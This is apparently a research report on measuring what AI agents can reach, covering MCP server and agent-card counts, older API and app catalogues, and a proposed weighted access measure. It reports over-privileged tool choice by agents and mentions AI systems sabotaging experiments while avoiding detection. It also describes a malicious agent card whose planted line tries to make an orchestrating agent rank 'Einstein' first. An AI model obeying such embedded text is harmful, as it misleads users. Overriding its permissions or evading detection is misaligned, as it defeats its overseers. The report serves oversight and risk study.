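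Cloudflare's own tool may have contributed to the growth. It scores any website's readiness for agents and, for each failed check, provides a prompt for the owner to give to a coding agent. Some owners may have added a server card to raise their score, even if no agent user had asked for one.

The figures for WebMCP are less stable. LLMBase shows it on 2,853 sites in October and 1,810 in November. It is more likely that one website platform made a change, or that Cloudflare or LLMBase changed how it counts, than that a thousand sites separately decided to remove it. An article on freeCodeCamp earlier reported no WebMCP on 111,076 popular sites, but its search was for an HTTP header, and a page can offer tools without one.

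Adoption of llms.txt is much higher, but estimates vary widely. HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, found valid files on 2.13% of desktop pages in July 2025. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that 11.72% of about five million hosts returned a text file. veda.ng (2026) checked 50,000 domains in September 2026 and found valid files on 6.62%.

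These samples differ too much to show a trend, but Originality.ai followed more than 3 million sites for a year. Its count of llms.txt files rose from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026). Because llms.txt only guides reading, this growth has little to do with what agents can reach. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the files received no requests.

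| Source | Date | Sample | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | July 2025 | About 12.9 million sites | llms.txt on 2.13% of desktop pages |
| Originality.ai, in PPC Land | May 2026 | More than 3 million sites | 36,120 llms.txt files |
| Common Crawl | July 2026 | About 5 million hosts | llms.txt on 11.72% |
| Lane | July 2026 | 22,341 hosts in an API catalogue | 65 agent cards |
| veda.ng | September 2026 | 50,000 domains | llms.txt on 6.62%; 910 live MCP servers |
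| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | Published November 2026 | 36.1 million domains | 310 agent cards |
| Cloudflare, in LLMBase | 23 November 2026 | Top 200,000 domains, after exclusions | 878 server cards; 1,077 API catalogues; WebMCP on 1,810 sites |

### Files without a service, and services without a file

A website can return a successful response for a file that doesn't exist. Common Crawl requested llms.txt and its longer version, llms-full.txt, and received 1,287,207 successful responses. About 519,000 were ordinary web pages, because many sites return the same page for any unknown address. Another 137,000 were copies of robots.txt. After removing these, files in other wrong formats, and 14,191 empty files, Common Crawl had 584,107 files, less than half the number of successful responses. About 2.5% of the remaining files came from parked domains advertised for sale.

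Website platforms create many of the files by default. Common Crawl found that 68% came from templates and the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%, or about 241,000 files. Wix's files include the address of an MCP endpoint, so a site's owner may be offering a service to agents without knowing it. Common Crawl did not test the endpoints, but if they all work, Wix's default alone added far more MCP addresses to the web than the official registry had servers in August.

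veda.ng did test for live servers, by sending each domain an MCP handshake, and found 910. They gave identical replies and offered the same tool for searching a shop's catalogue, because all of them ran on one commerce platform. veda.ng therefore counts no independent deployments. This is a fair conclusion about demand, since a single company made the decision. It is less fair about reach, because an agent can use the 910 servers to search the stock of 910 different shops. The best description is one kind of operation, available on 910 systems.

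A file's content can also be misleading, because the skills listed on a card are only claims by its publisher, who wants to attract work. Two annotators working with Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged the 310 cards by their text alone and found 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent called Einstein, contained an instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. An orchestrating agent that read the card might have obeyed that instruction.

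Many services with accurate discovery files are closed to most agents. Anyone can read Atlassian's card, but it is partly meant to describe how an agent must authenticate before sending a request, so it is of no use to an agent whose user has no account. A2A makes authentication optional, so other agents may accept tasks from anyone. Both kinds of card count equally in a total, although a crawler could separate many of them by reading the field for login methods.

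One service can also have several files. API Evangelist publishes its MCP server card at three addresses, partly because the location was not yet settled. A crawler that counted files instead of sites would count this server three times.

Crawls also miss services that work. The first veda.ng scan sent requests too quickly, and 95% of homepages failed to load. In a slower scan, the scores of three well-known sites rose from 6 out of 100 to between 37 and 46. Crawls can miss servers without cards too, but researchers can find them by sending MCP requests to known addresses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies that confirmed 7,973 and 640 live servers this way.

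A catalogue can miss a heavily used integration. According to *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI*, the APIs.io catalogue listed Neon's skills but not its busy MCP server, and gave the company an agent-readiness score of only 24.7, with no credit for the server.

The server's address is mcp.neon.tech, so a crawler that looked only at neon.com would not find it unless that site had a file pointing there. Omissions in one count can also carry over to another. Lane took the hosts for the A2A search from the APIs.io catalogue, so the search could not find a card on any host missing from that catalogue.

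### Reach through other agents

Even a perfect count of agent cards would be hard to turn into a measure of reach, because an agent may reach whatever the agents it instructs can reach. Suppose a user's assistant can read and edit a calendar and send tasks to a travel company's agent, which can search for flights, book them and email travellers. That company's agent can in turn send tasks to a payment company's agent, which can charge a card and issue a refund.

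| Agent | Own operations | Can instruct | Operations it may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2 | Travel agent | 7 |
| Travel agent | 3 | Payment agent | 5 |
| Payment agent | 2 | None | 2 |

In general,

*R*(*a*) = *T*(*a*) ∪ *R*(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ *R*(*b*ₖ)

where *T*(*a*) is the set of operations that agent *a* can carry out with its own tools, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are the agents it can instruct, and ∪ combines the sets without counting any operation twice.

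An inventory of the assistant's tools would show two operations, although the assistant may reach seven. The last column of the table adds up to 14, twice the number of different operations, because it counts the payment agent's two operations three times and the travel agent's three twice. If the payment agent could also instruct the assistant, each agent might reach all seven operations and the sum would be 21, even though no operation had been added.

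The assistant's possible reach depends as much on the links between agents as on the agents themselves. If the travel company stopped using the payment agent, that reach would fall from seven operations to five, even though the number of cards and tools stayed the same. If the payment company added a tool for bank transfers, all three agents might gain an operation, even if the assistant's owner changed nothing.

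Seven is an upper limit, because the travel agent decides how to carry out each task. It might charge a card only for the price of a booking and leave refunds to its staff. The assistant could then trigger only six of the seven operations, and couldn't choose how much to charge. Permissions are also harder to trace than with a direct connection. The user has let the assistant send tasks to the travel agent, but the travel agent charges the card through its own access to the payment agent, which the user never granted. The assistant's log might show only one task, "book the flight", while another company holds the payment record.

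An outsider can't work out these links from the cards. The travel agent's card might list one skill, booking trips, without naming the three tools behind it or the payment agent. A2A omits such details so that companies can work together without disclosing how their agents operate. The companies could measure indirect reach from their own logs if they gave each user's request an identifier and passed it along with every task. They could then count each operation that followed from a request once, however many agents had handled the request.

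## What earlier counts of APIs and apps measured

MCP is only two years old, so nobody can yet check early counts of its servers against what happened later. Researchers have done this for older catalogues of web APIs, home-automation services, phone apps and software packages, going back to see how many entries worked and how many people used them.

### ProgrammableWeb and the growth of public APIs

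John Musser founded ProgrammableWeb in 2005 as a public directory of web APIs. The site also listed mashups, web applications built on such APIs. Many mashups displayed another service's data on Google Maps.

The directory's growth accelerated in its early years. Lane (2011), in *Programmable Web*, reported that the first 1,000 APIs took more than three years to collect, the second 1,000 less than two years, and the third about nine months. The Next Web (2012) reported that the total reached 5,000 in February 2012, and recommended APIs as the best way for a company, especially one with a social product, to attract users.

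The analyst firm KuppingerCole (2012) described growth of roughly 100% a year since 2005 and expected about 30,000 APIs by 2016. These figures are inconsistent, since doubling every year from 5,000 in February 2012 would have given 80,000 by February 2016. The directory was also growing more slowly than 100% a year, from 3,000 to 5,000 in eleven months.

By May 2012, growth in the number of APIs listed in ProgrammableWeb's directory seemed to be slowing. KuppingerCole's analyst guessed that companies were now building private APIs, which the directory couldn't list, but admitted having no data on this. 3Scale, which sells software for running APIs, then reported that its business was growing fastest among companies that did not publish their APIs. It estimated that there were about 250,000 public and private APIs in total. 3Scale profits from API growth, so its estimate may be too high, but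 if it was roughly right, ProgrammableWeb listed about 2% of all APIs.

The ProgrammableWeb directory had 23,881 APIs in January 2021 and slightly fewer in mid-2022. It had never reached 30,000 when Salesforce, which had acquired the site's owner, closed it in October 2022. In *ProgrammableWeb is Shutting Down*, Lane (2022) describes the site in its last years as "a static API directory".

APIs were still widely used. Nordic APIs' *20 Impressive API Economy Statistics* cites a 2020 survey in which 69% of developers used APIs from other companies. The same article treats ProgrammableWeb's total as a useful approximation of how many APIs existed, even though some entries might be defunct. API Evangelist, Lane's website, explains that the total was too low because the directory's editors could include only the APIs they had time to catalogue.

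### How many of the listed APIs worked and had users

The directory also listed many dead APIs. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Correction and Evolution Analysis of the ProgrammableWeb Service Ecosystem*, sent requests to each API's address. They classed an API as dead only if it was described as dead, its address was unreachable or the request returned a "not found" error. Even by this lenient test, only 44.7% of the APIs still worked.

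ProgrammableWeb's section for dead APIs contained only 14.8% of them. The number of APIs that the site presented as available was therefore about twice the number that worked. The site's dates were also unreliable. One API had supposedly died in April 2014, although its entry dated from January 2020.

After correcting for dead entries, Liu and colleagues found that the number of working APIs started to fall after 2014, even though new ones kept appearing at a steady rate. The timing is approximate because they had to estimate when most APIs had stopped working, by drawing lifetimes at random from a distribution based on APIs with more reliable dates. The low number of working APIs in 2020 doesn't depend on those estimates.

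The mashups give some idea of which APIs developers used. *Innovation in the Programmable Web* (Yu and Woodard, 2009) examined the 590 APIs and 2,664 mashups that the site had listed by December 2007. About half of the APIs were in no mashup at all. Google Maps was in 1,048 mashups, and the ten most popular APIs accounted for well over half of all uses.

The share was even lower near the end. A later revision of *Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Round Service Bundle Recommendation in Iterative Mashup Development* (Ma, Geng and colleagues, 2021) used data on 22,813 APIs collected on 30 June 2022. After entries without descriptions and mashups with only one API were removed, the remaining mashups used 879 APIs, or 3.9% of those collected. This figure isn't directly comparable with Yu and Woodard's, which includes mashups with a single API.

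The other 96% may still have had users, since a shop that took payments through an API had little reason to submit its website as a mashup. Liu and colleagues found that few new mashups appeared after 2014 and suggest that developers had moved to mobile apps, many of which also call APIs. Each mashup on the list also counted equally, whether it was a hobby project or an application with a million users.

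Records of use go out of date as well. Liu and colleagues found 185 mashups that combined Twitter with Google Maps, the most common pairing, but only 63 still worked. Ranking APIs by the number of mashups ever built would therefore have measured their past popularity.

Yu and Woodard found that less popular APIs added variety, accounting for many of the links between very different kinds of service. One application, for example, showed the places named in popular songs. Their comparison with a random network probably exaggerates the effect, because the random network included APIs that no mashup used.

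### Services and applets on IFTTT

IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs rules called applets, which link a trigger in one service to an action in another. For example, an applet can turn a user's Philips Hue lamps blue when it starts to rain. An IFTTT service is much like an agent integration because it connects to an outside system, offers a list of operations and usually needs the user's login.

*IFTTT vs. Zapier* (2017) counted 350 services on IFTTT and 701 on Zapier in September 2016. IFTTT's services also had fewer triggers and actions on average, so Zapier could probably do more than twice as much as IFTTT.

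Mi, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Characterization of IFTTT*, copied IFTTT's public catalogue every week from November 2016 to April 2017. Over this period, the number of services rose by 11%, triggers by 31% and actions by 27%. A count of services would have missed most of the growth in what the platform could do, because companies were adding triggers and actions to services that IFTTT already listed.

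In late March 2017 the catalogue had 408 services and about 320,000 applets, which users had added to their accounts 23 million times. The number of applets is a poor measure of reach, since all of them drew on the same 408 services. The top 1% of applets accounted for 84.1% of adds and the top 10% for 97.6%, so the remaining 288,000 or so averaged about two adds each. The effective number of applets, meaning the number of equally popular applets that would give the same concentration of adds, was at most about 4,500.

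Use was spread unevenly across the kinds of service too:

| Kind of service | Share of services | Share of adds, as trigger | Share of adds, as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home devices | 37.7% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Notes, reminders and other personal data | 10.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% |
| Social networks and sharing | 5.6% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Cloud storage | 2.5% | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Time and location | 1.2% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
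| Email | 1.0% | 4.4% | 12.8% |

Connected devices of all kinds, including cars and wearables, made up 52% of IFTTT's services but only 16% of its use. Most people used IFTTT to link websites and apps, although the list of services alone would suggest a home-automation platform. Devices accounted for so many services because many companies made them and each manufacturer typically needed its own service, while email needed only about four services in total.

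Use of connected devices was itself concentrated. Users added applets triggered by Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, 1.2 million times, more than half of the total for all connected devices. The most popular actions with these devices were changes to Philips Hue lights.

Adds are an imperfect measure of use, because an applet might run every day or never after someone adds it. Mi and colleagues also could not see private applets. But their study did record the permissions users had to grant. IFTTT asked for all of a service's permissions at once, so someone who added an applet that only reacted to new email also had to let IFTTT delete and send messages. These users granted much more access than their applets used, and counting services or adds would not have shown this.

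### App stores and changes in the rules

App stores are much larger catalogues, and their owners can change the totals by changing the rules. Google Play fell from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million in April 2025, according to data from the research firm Appfigures reported by Android Authority (2025). Google had tightened its quality rules to exclude spam, deceptive apps and apps that did very little.

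According to PhoneArena, Apple's App Store stayed at about 1.64 million apps over the same period. If Google mostly removed apps that did nothing useful, Android users lost very little, even though the number of apps available to them fell by about half.

The total can also stay steady while many apps enter and leave the store. Figures in Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) imply that about 450,000 new iPhone apps were released in 2024. Since the total hardly rose, a similar number must have left the store.

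The number of new apps released each year has varied widely. Appfigures counted over 1 million on Apple's store in 2016, 474,000 in 2018 and 557,000 in 2025, with a few weeks of the year left. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports that developers released 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and considers AI coding tools the likely cause. These figures come from another research firm, Sensor Tower, so they don't exactly continue Appfigures' series.

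By the end of June, the total for 2026 was almost 560,000 new apps, about as many as Appfigures had counted for nearly all of 2025. TechSpot (2026) describes most of the new apps as apparently low-quality and AI-generated. Some may still be useful to the few people who wanted them, but the number of new apps is no longer a good measure of how many ideas developers thought were worth months of work.

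### A flood of junk packages on npm

People can also pad a catalogue on purpose. In November 2025, Amazon researchers identified more than 150,000 junk packages on npm (AWS, *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*). The packages had no useful function and most likely no intended users. Their publishers wanted rewards from tea.xyz, which pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency.

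Each package contained a file linking it to a cryptocurrency wallet. An attempt to reward useful software had given people a reason to inflate the figures used to measure it. Automated scripts copied and published the packages, and made them depend on one another in circles. This raised both the number of packages and the number of other packages that seemed to rely on each one, so the developers looked more productive and their work more popular.

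The Hacker News (2025) reported that one script published a new package every 7 to 10 seconds, or between 8,600 and 12,300 a day. (The article gives 17,000 a day, which would require one every five seconds.) At one package every 7 to 10 seconds, a single script could publish 21,643 packages in two or three days, which is the number of servers Kraishan found in the official MCP Registry.

The registry's identity check might not prevent such a flood, because one account can publish many servers under a name it controls. Maintainers remove spam by hand, which would be slow. Paying developers by the number of servers they publish, or by how many other projects depend on those servers, would create the same incentive that tea.xyz did.

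### What carries over to agent integrations

ProgrammableWeb's early growth was a reasonable sign of developers' interest, because a company had to build and document an API before anyone could list it, and editors decided what to include. The first MCP servers also took some effort to write. Coding agents now write many of them, so recent growth in the number of servers is harder to interpret, much like the rise in new iPhone apps.

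The older counts both understated and overstated growth. ProgrammableWeb's total levelled off while companies built APIs that it never listed, and npm gained 150,000 packages that did nothing. Similarly, agents' reach could grow through private servers while the MCP server count stays flat, or stay the same while the count doubles.

Dead entries may become a problem sooner for MCP. More than half of ProgrammableWeb's APIs were dead after 15 years, while 48% of the remote servers in the *MCPEvol-Bench* test were failing after 12 weeks. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because only the *MCPEvol-Bench* test counted a rejected request as a failure.

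In the older catalogues for which there is data, use was usually concentrated on a few entries, so it isn't surprising that a few MCP servers have most of the downloads. Concentrated downloads don't mean that agents can reach only a few systems. Google Maps dominated the mashups, but developers could still use hundreds of other APIs.

### Where the comparison fails

To build a mashup, a developer had to find each API, read its documentation, usually get a key, and write code to connect it. This work probably helps explain why new mashups used only 1.2 to 2.5 APIs on average. IFTTT made combining services easier, but someone still had to pick each trigger and action in advance. Its 1,490 triggers and 957 actions could form about 1.4 million pairs, but people had no reason to try most of them.

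The 3.9% of ProgrammableWeb's APIs found in mashups is a poor forecast of the share of MCP servers that agents will use, because an agent can choose several tools during a task and pass the result of one to the next. It may use a combination that no person thought of, and use it only once.

People still limit which tools an agent can choose from, because someone usually has to connect and authorise each server, and most MCP users have only a few. But a person no longer has to approve each combination in advance. Experience with the older catalogues is therefore a better guide to which integrations people will connect than to what agents will do with them.

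Agents can also write missing integrations. If ProgrammableWeb listed no suitable API, a developer might have spent days finding one elsewhere and learning to use it. An agent that can run code may do the same within minutes, without publishing anything.

Some limits on API access apply to both agents and developers. Nordic APIs' *Why Public APIs Are Shuttering in the Age of AI* reports that Netflix closed its public API in 2014 and that Twitter ended free access to its own in 2023. Slack and Salesforce have recently restricted theirs. An agent can write correct code for such an API and still fail if the owner won't issue a key.

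## Combining counts, use and privileges in one measure

Server counts, usage records and permission lists each capture part of what agents can reach. One way to combine them is to count the outside systems agents can access and weight each by what agents are allowed to do there.

### Building the measure

The measure counts outside systems rather than servers. Ten Gmail servers and a browser logged in to Gmail together count as one system. A shell can reach every system that accepts a login stored on the machine, so it counts as three if the machine has logins for GitHub, a cloud account and a payroll service. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes earlier work that similarly maps permissions as a network and defines the scope of an attack as everything a user can reach in it.

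An agent counts towards a system only if it has live access, meaning a working connection and a credential the system still accepts. Installing a server without ever logging in to it adds nothing.

Each system then gets a weight for the strongest operation the agent may carry out there, meaning the one with the largest expected loss from a mistaken call. Using only the strongest operation prevents a server with 100 tools from scoring higher than one that can do the same things with two. It also accounts for agents that use more privileges than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a weaker one would have been enough.

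The weight should also reflect limits on the operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege to the choice of tool and to details such as the recipient and the amount. Permission to pay up to $50 should therefore get a lower weight than permission to pay any sum.

The combined measure is

*M* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

| Symbol | Meaning | Who holds the data |
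|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of distinct systems | Registries for public servers, gateway operators for internal ones |
| *N* | Number of deployed agents | AI providers and the organisations that run agents |
| *a*ᵢ | Share of the *N* agents with live access to system *i* | Service owners, gateway operators and AI providers, each for some of the agents |
| *v*ᵢ | Average weight of the strongest operation on system *i*, among agents with access | Service owners and administrators for permissions, the organisation at risk for the size of the loss |

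The weight has to be an average because agents have different permissions on the same system. If 99 agents can only read a payroll system and one can change salaries, giving all 100 the weight for changing salaries would greatly overstate their reach. With averages, *M* equals the mean score per agent, where an agent's score is the sum of the weights of its systems.

Service owners can count access to their own system through any protocol, because they issue the credentials. But they often can't tell an agent from a person using the same browser session. Everyone who contributes data also has to count agents the same way, since a coding agent that starts ten copies of itself could count as one agent or ten.

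Security researchers have built similar measures for ordinary software. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes one that scores each way into a program by dividing the damage an attacker could do by the effort of gaining access. According to *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021), such scores are meant for comparing two versions of a system. Similarly, *M* is better for following one group of agents over time than for comparing companies that estimate their losses differently.

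An agent with a lower score isn't always safer, either. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which shrinks the attack surface but may not improve security. Disconnecting an agent from a backup service would lower *M* but could make it harder to recover from the agent's mistakes.

### Two invented agents

Suppose a research agent has 200 read-only servers. Many overlap, so they reach 120 distinct systems. Each system has a weight of 10, the same as the weather reader in the earlier example.

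A second agent has a shell and administrator credentials for a company's cloud account, but no servers. The account holds five systems: a customer database, file storage, backups, the company's website and its login service. Wiping one of them would cost $80,000 on average. Half of that loss would be permanent, and half of all mistaken commands would get past human approval, so each system has a weight of 80,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20,000.

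| Agent | Servers | Distinct systems | Weight of each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 200 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Cloud agent | 0 | 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

A count of servers would put the cloud agent last, but its score is 83 times as high. This result depends on weights proportional to losses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead rates resources from 0 to 1, giving a calendar entry 0.14 and a production database 0.88. If each of the research agent's systems scored half as much as the calendar entry, and each of the cloud agent's scored as much as the database, the research agent would come first, with a total of 8.4 against the cloud agent's 4.4.

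*Bounded Agents* uses its ratings to limit what agents can delegate to one another, and doesn't add them up across an agent's systems. Ratings on a short scale can work well for limiting delegation, but adding them up implies that seven calendars matter more than a production database.

### Which inputs matter most

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, 990 like the research agent and ten like the cloud agent. Then *M* = 0.99 × 1,200 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 2,188. The table varies one input at a time, over wide ranges because outsiders usually know little about these inputs.

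| Input | Base value | Range | Resulting *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct systems behind the 200 servers | 120 | 60 to 200 | 1,594 to 2,980 |
| Chance that a mistaken command gets past approval | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 1,388 to 3,188 |
| Systems in the cloud account | 5 | 1 to 20 | 1,388 to 5,188 |
| Share of agents with administrator credentials | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 1,299 to 11,080 |
| Loss if a cloud system is wiped | $80,000 | $8,000 to $800,000 | 1,288 to 11,188 |
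| Weight of reading one system | 10 | 1 to 100 | 1,119 to 12,880 |

Public registries help mainly with the first row, which changes the result by less than a factor of two. The last three rows each change it by a factor of eight or more, and they depend on private permissions and judgements about harm. A more accurate count of public servers would therefore improve *M* only a little, and much less than finding out whether one agent in 1,000 or one in ten has administrator credentials.

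Multiplying percentages from different studies to fill gaps in the data can give misleading results. In Stein's data, 58% of verified servers had at least one action tool, and Afsar found that 48.8% of randomly chosen npm servers completed the opening handshake. Multiplying these gives an estimate that 28% of servers both work and can act. But even if both rates applied to the same servers, the true share could be between 7% and 49%, depending on whether servers with action tools are more or less likely to work.

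The two rates don't apply to the same servers. Stein counted documented projects that at least one other person had starred, while Afsar drew packages from a registry. Combining five or six such rates could give a result that is wrong by a large factor, even if every study is right. Following a single sample of servers from listing to use, and recording which ones drop out at each step, would avoid this problem.

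### The Bank of England and the tool monitor

The Bank of England began working with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 to understand the risks that advanced AI agents could pose to financial stability. As part of this collaboration, Stein's tool monitor tracks the growing number of public servers that can make payments. The institute also has a dashboard of monthly tool installs, which Stein describes in a summary of the work.

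The monitor's main advantage is speed. A server that gives agents a wallet at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025. The official version followed in April, and Coinbase's website announced an agent wallet around the middle of the year. Surveys of financial firms had still not picked up agent wallets when Stein compared four ways of monitoring agents:

| Criterion | Public tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys | Usage data from AI providers |
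|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early indicator | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Wide coverage | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Can identify user groups | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Region-specific | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Efficient and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

Stein recommends tool monitoring for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys and usage data for closer study. A rise in payment tools might lead a regulator to ask particular firms for interviews or records. Usage data has the widest coverage, but Stein expects that AI providers don't monitor the highest-stakes uses. These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than test results. The criteria also leave out permissions, so a regulator would have to request data on them separately to calculate *M*.

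Stein warns that tool monitoring will stop being useful if agents build their own tools. This applies less to *M* because it counts access to systems. An agent that writes its own payment code still needs a credential that the payment company accepts.

The Bank also uses a survey of firms every two years, a consortium of AI experts, roundtables, market intelligence and the work with the institute (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, reported in April that financial firms did not seem to have adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Breeden's letter doesn't mention the tool monitor, so it gives no evidence that the count of payment servers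 influenced this request.

Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that by June, Breeden doubted people could realistically approve every action an agent takes. If the cloud agent acted without any approval, its score would double.

In November the committee considered what could happen if many agents reacted to similar information. It warned that they could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *M* doesn't capture this danger because it adds agents' scores as if their mistakes were unrelated. A thousand trading agents selling at once can do far more damage than a thousand making separate errors. For finance, Stein suggests also tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or periods, and how closely their actions are correlated.

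Some agent payments may not involve an MCP server, so a monitor of MCP servers could miss them. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes separate protocols for paying at online checkouts. In an earlier post on the same blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) proposed using payment systems to monitor and control agents.

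A payment company sees each payment whichever tool the agent used, but it may not know that an agent made the payment. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). If the final rules required agents to identify themselves when they pay, payment companies could directly count the agents with live access.

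### Other proposals for tracking access

Several proposals would have AI companies track their own agents' permissions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies keep permission lists for AI used in research, and consider these lists among the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) focuses on what agents can use without human approval, starting with the computing power they can assign to experiments. If agents can coordinate, it counts their permissions together, so a company couldn't lower its figures by splitting one powerful agent into ten weaker ones.

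Other proposals would apply to any organisation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for a real-time view of each agent's total privileges across all systems, which is close to an agent's score in *M*. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) provides a standard record of an agent's authority and a risk score with six inputs, including autonomy, data sensitivity and the agent's most dangerous tool. The record is easier to adopt because organisations can mark a field as unknown instead of revealing a secret, but a regulator would need to know how many fields are unknown before comparing scores.

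Public services could themselves collect data on agents' access to them. *RADAR* (2026) suggests that governments should regularly test whether agents can use their websites, and explores registries of certified agents that residents could authorise to act for them. The tests would measure available reach, and the residents' authorisations would show granted reach.

Any of these records would go out of date as permissions change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore favours giving regulators under the EU's AI Act a continuous view of how agents behave, rather than one-off reports. It stresses that this would take staff, money and technical infrastructure as well as new rules.

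### Testing the measure

The most direct test is to compare *M* with what agents do in outside systems. Stein proposes measuring agents' actions on GitHub, the wider internet, digital markets and payment networks. Service owners could log those actions and check whether the inventory behind *M* already listed the agents' access. If 150 of 1,000 logged actions were on systems missing from the inventory, it would have failed to cover 15% of the logged actions.

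The reverse comparison, which looks for access that *M* includes but the logs never show, is less informative. If an agent never uses its right to delete a database, that doesn't show the right was harmless. *A Survey on Security Metrics* makes the same point about attack surfaces, that attackers may later use a route nobody used in the past. Logs can therefore reveal access that *M* leaves out, but a lack of use shows that *M* includes too much only if the system would have refused the operation.

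A good measure should also be higher where agents cause more harm. This is hard to test because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 1% of companies with low scores and 2% of those with high scores have a serious incident in a given year. A one-year study would need roughly 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Incident reports are biased as well. Chan and colleagues warn that counts of AI subversion, such as sabotaged experiments, could be far too low because the systems may try to avoid detection. Companies with good monitoring will also find more incidents, so they could look more dangerous than companies that detect none. *M* reflects how harmful a mistake would be but not how often agents make one. If a company switched to a more reliable model, incidents could fall while *M* stayed the same.

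For a regulator, the most useful test is whether *M* rises before incidents happen. Researchers would have to choose a warning level in advance, then count the incidents that followed a warning, the incidents that came without one and the false warnings. The Coinbase example doesn't meet this standard, because it shows that a public tool preceded an official product by three months, but not that the count rose before any harm. It is also a success chosen after the outcome was known, and a fair test would include payment tools that nobody went on to use.

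### One number or a small table

The main objection to an index like *M* is that it hides value judgements. The default formula in *Bounded Agents* weights the number of people or systems affected at 0.4, irreversibility at 0.4 and the sensitivity of the data at 0.2. With these weights, sending an external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. Swapping the weights for irreversibility and sensitivity lowers the email to 0.68 and raises the record to 0.78. Someone who sees only the final scores can't tell that the ranking depends on how much the author cares about privacy.

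An index can also hide changes that cancel each other out. Suppose over the next year the research agents in the example each gain access to 60 more systems, while the number of cloud agents falls from ten to four and the total number of agents stays at 1,000.

| Indicator | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | 2,188 | 2,193 |
| Systems that a research agent can read | 120 | 180 |
| Agents with administrator credentials | 10 | 4 |

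*M* hardly changes, even though agents can now read 50% more systems and the company has removed more than half of its most dangerous permissions. A privacy regulator would probably think things had got worse, while an engineer worried about deleted databases would think they had improved. Both can find the information they need in the separate indicators.

Chan and colleagues take this approach to automated AI research. They argue that no single metric tracks it perfectly, but several can make up for one another's weaknesses. A table for agents' access could also show how many agents can act without approval, how many of their permissions they used in the past month, and the effective number of systems they use. Companies could report sensitive rows to the government in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest for some of their metrics, and the government could publish only industry totals.

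Someone still has to choose the table's rows, and deciding which permissions count as dangerous is a value judgement. A regulator that can visit only 20 of 500 companies also needs a way to weigh the rows against one another to decide which companies to inspect first. It could calculate *M* with several sets of weights, start with the companies that rank high under all of them, and publish the weights so that others can dispute them.
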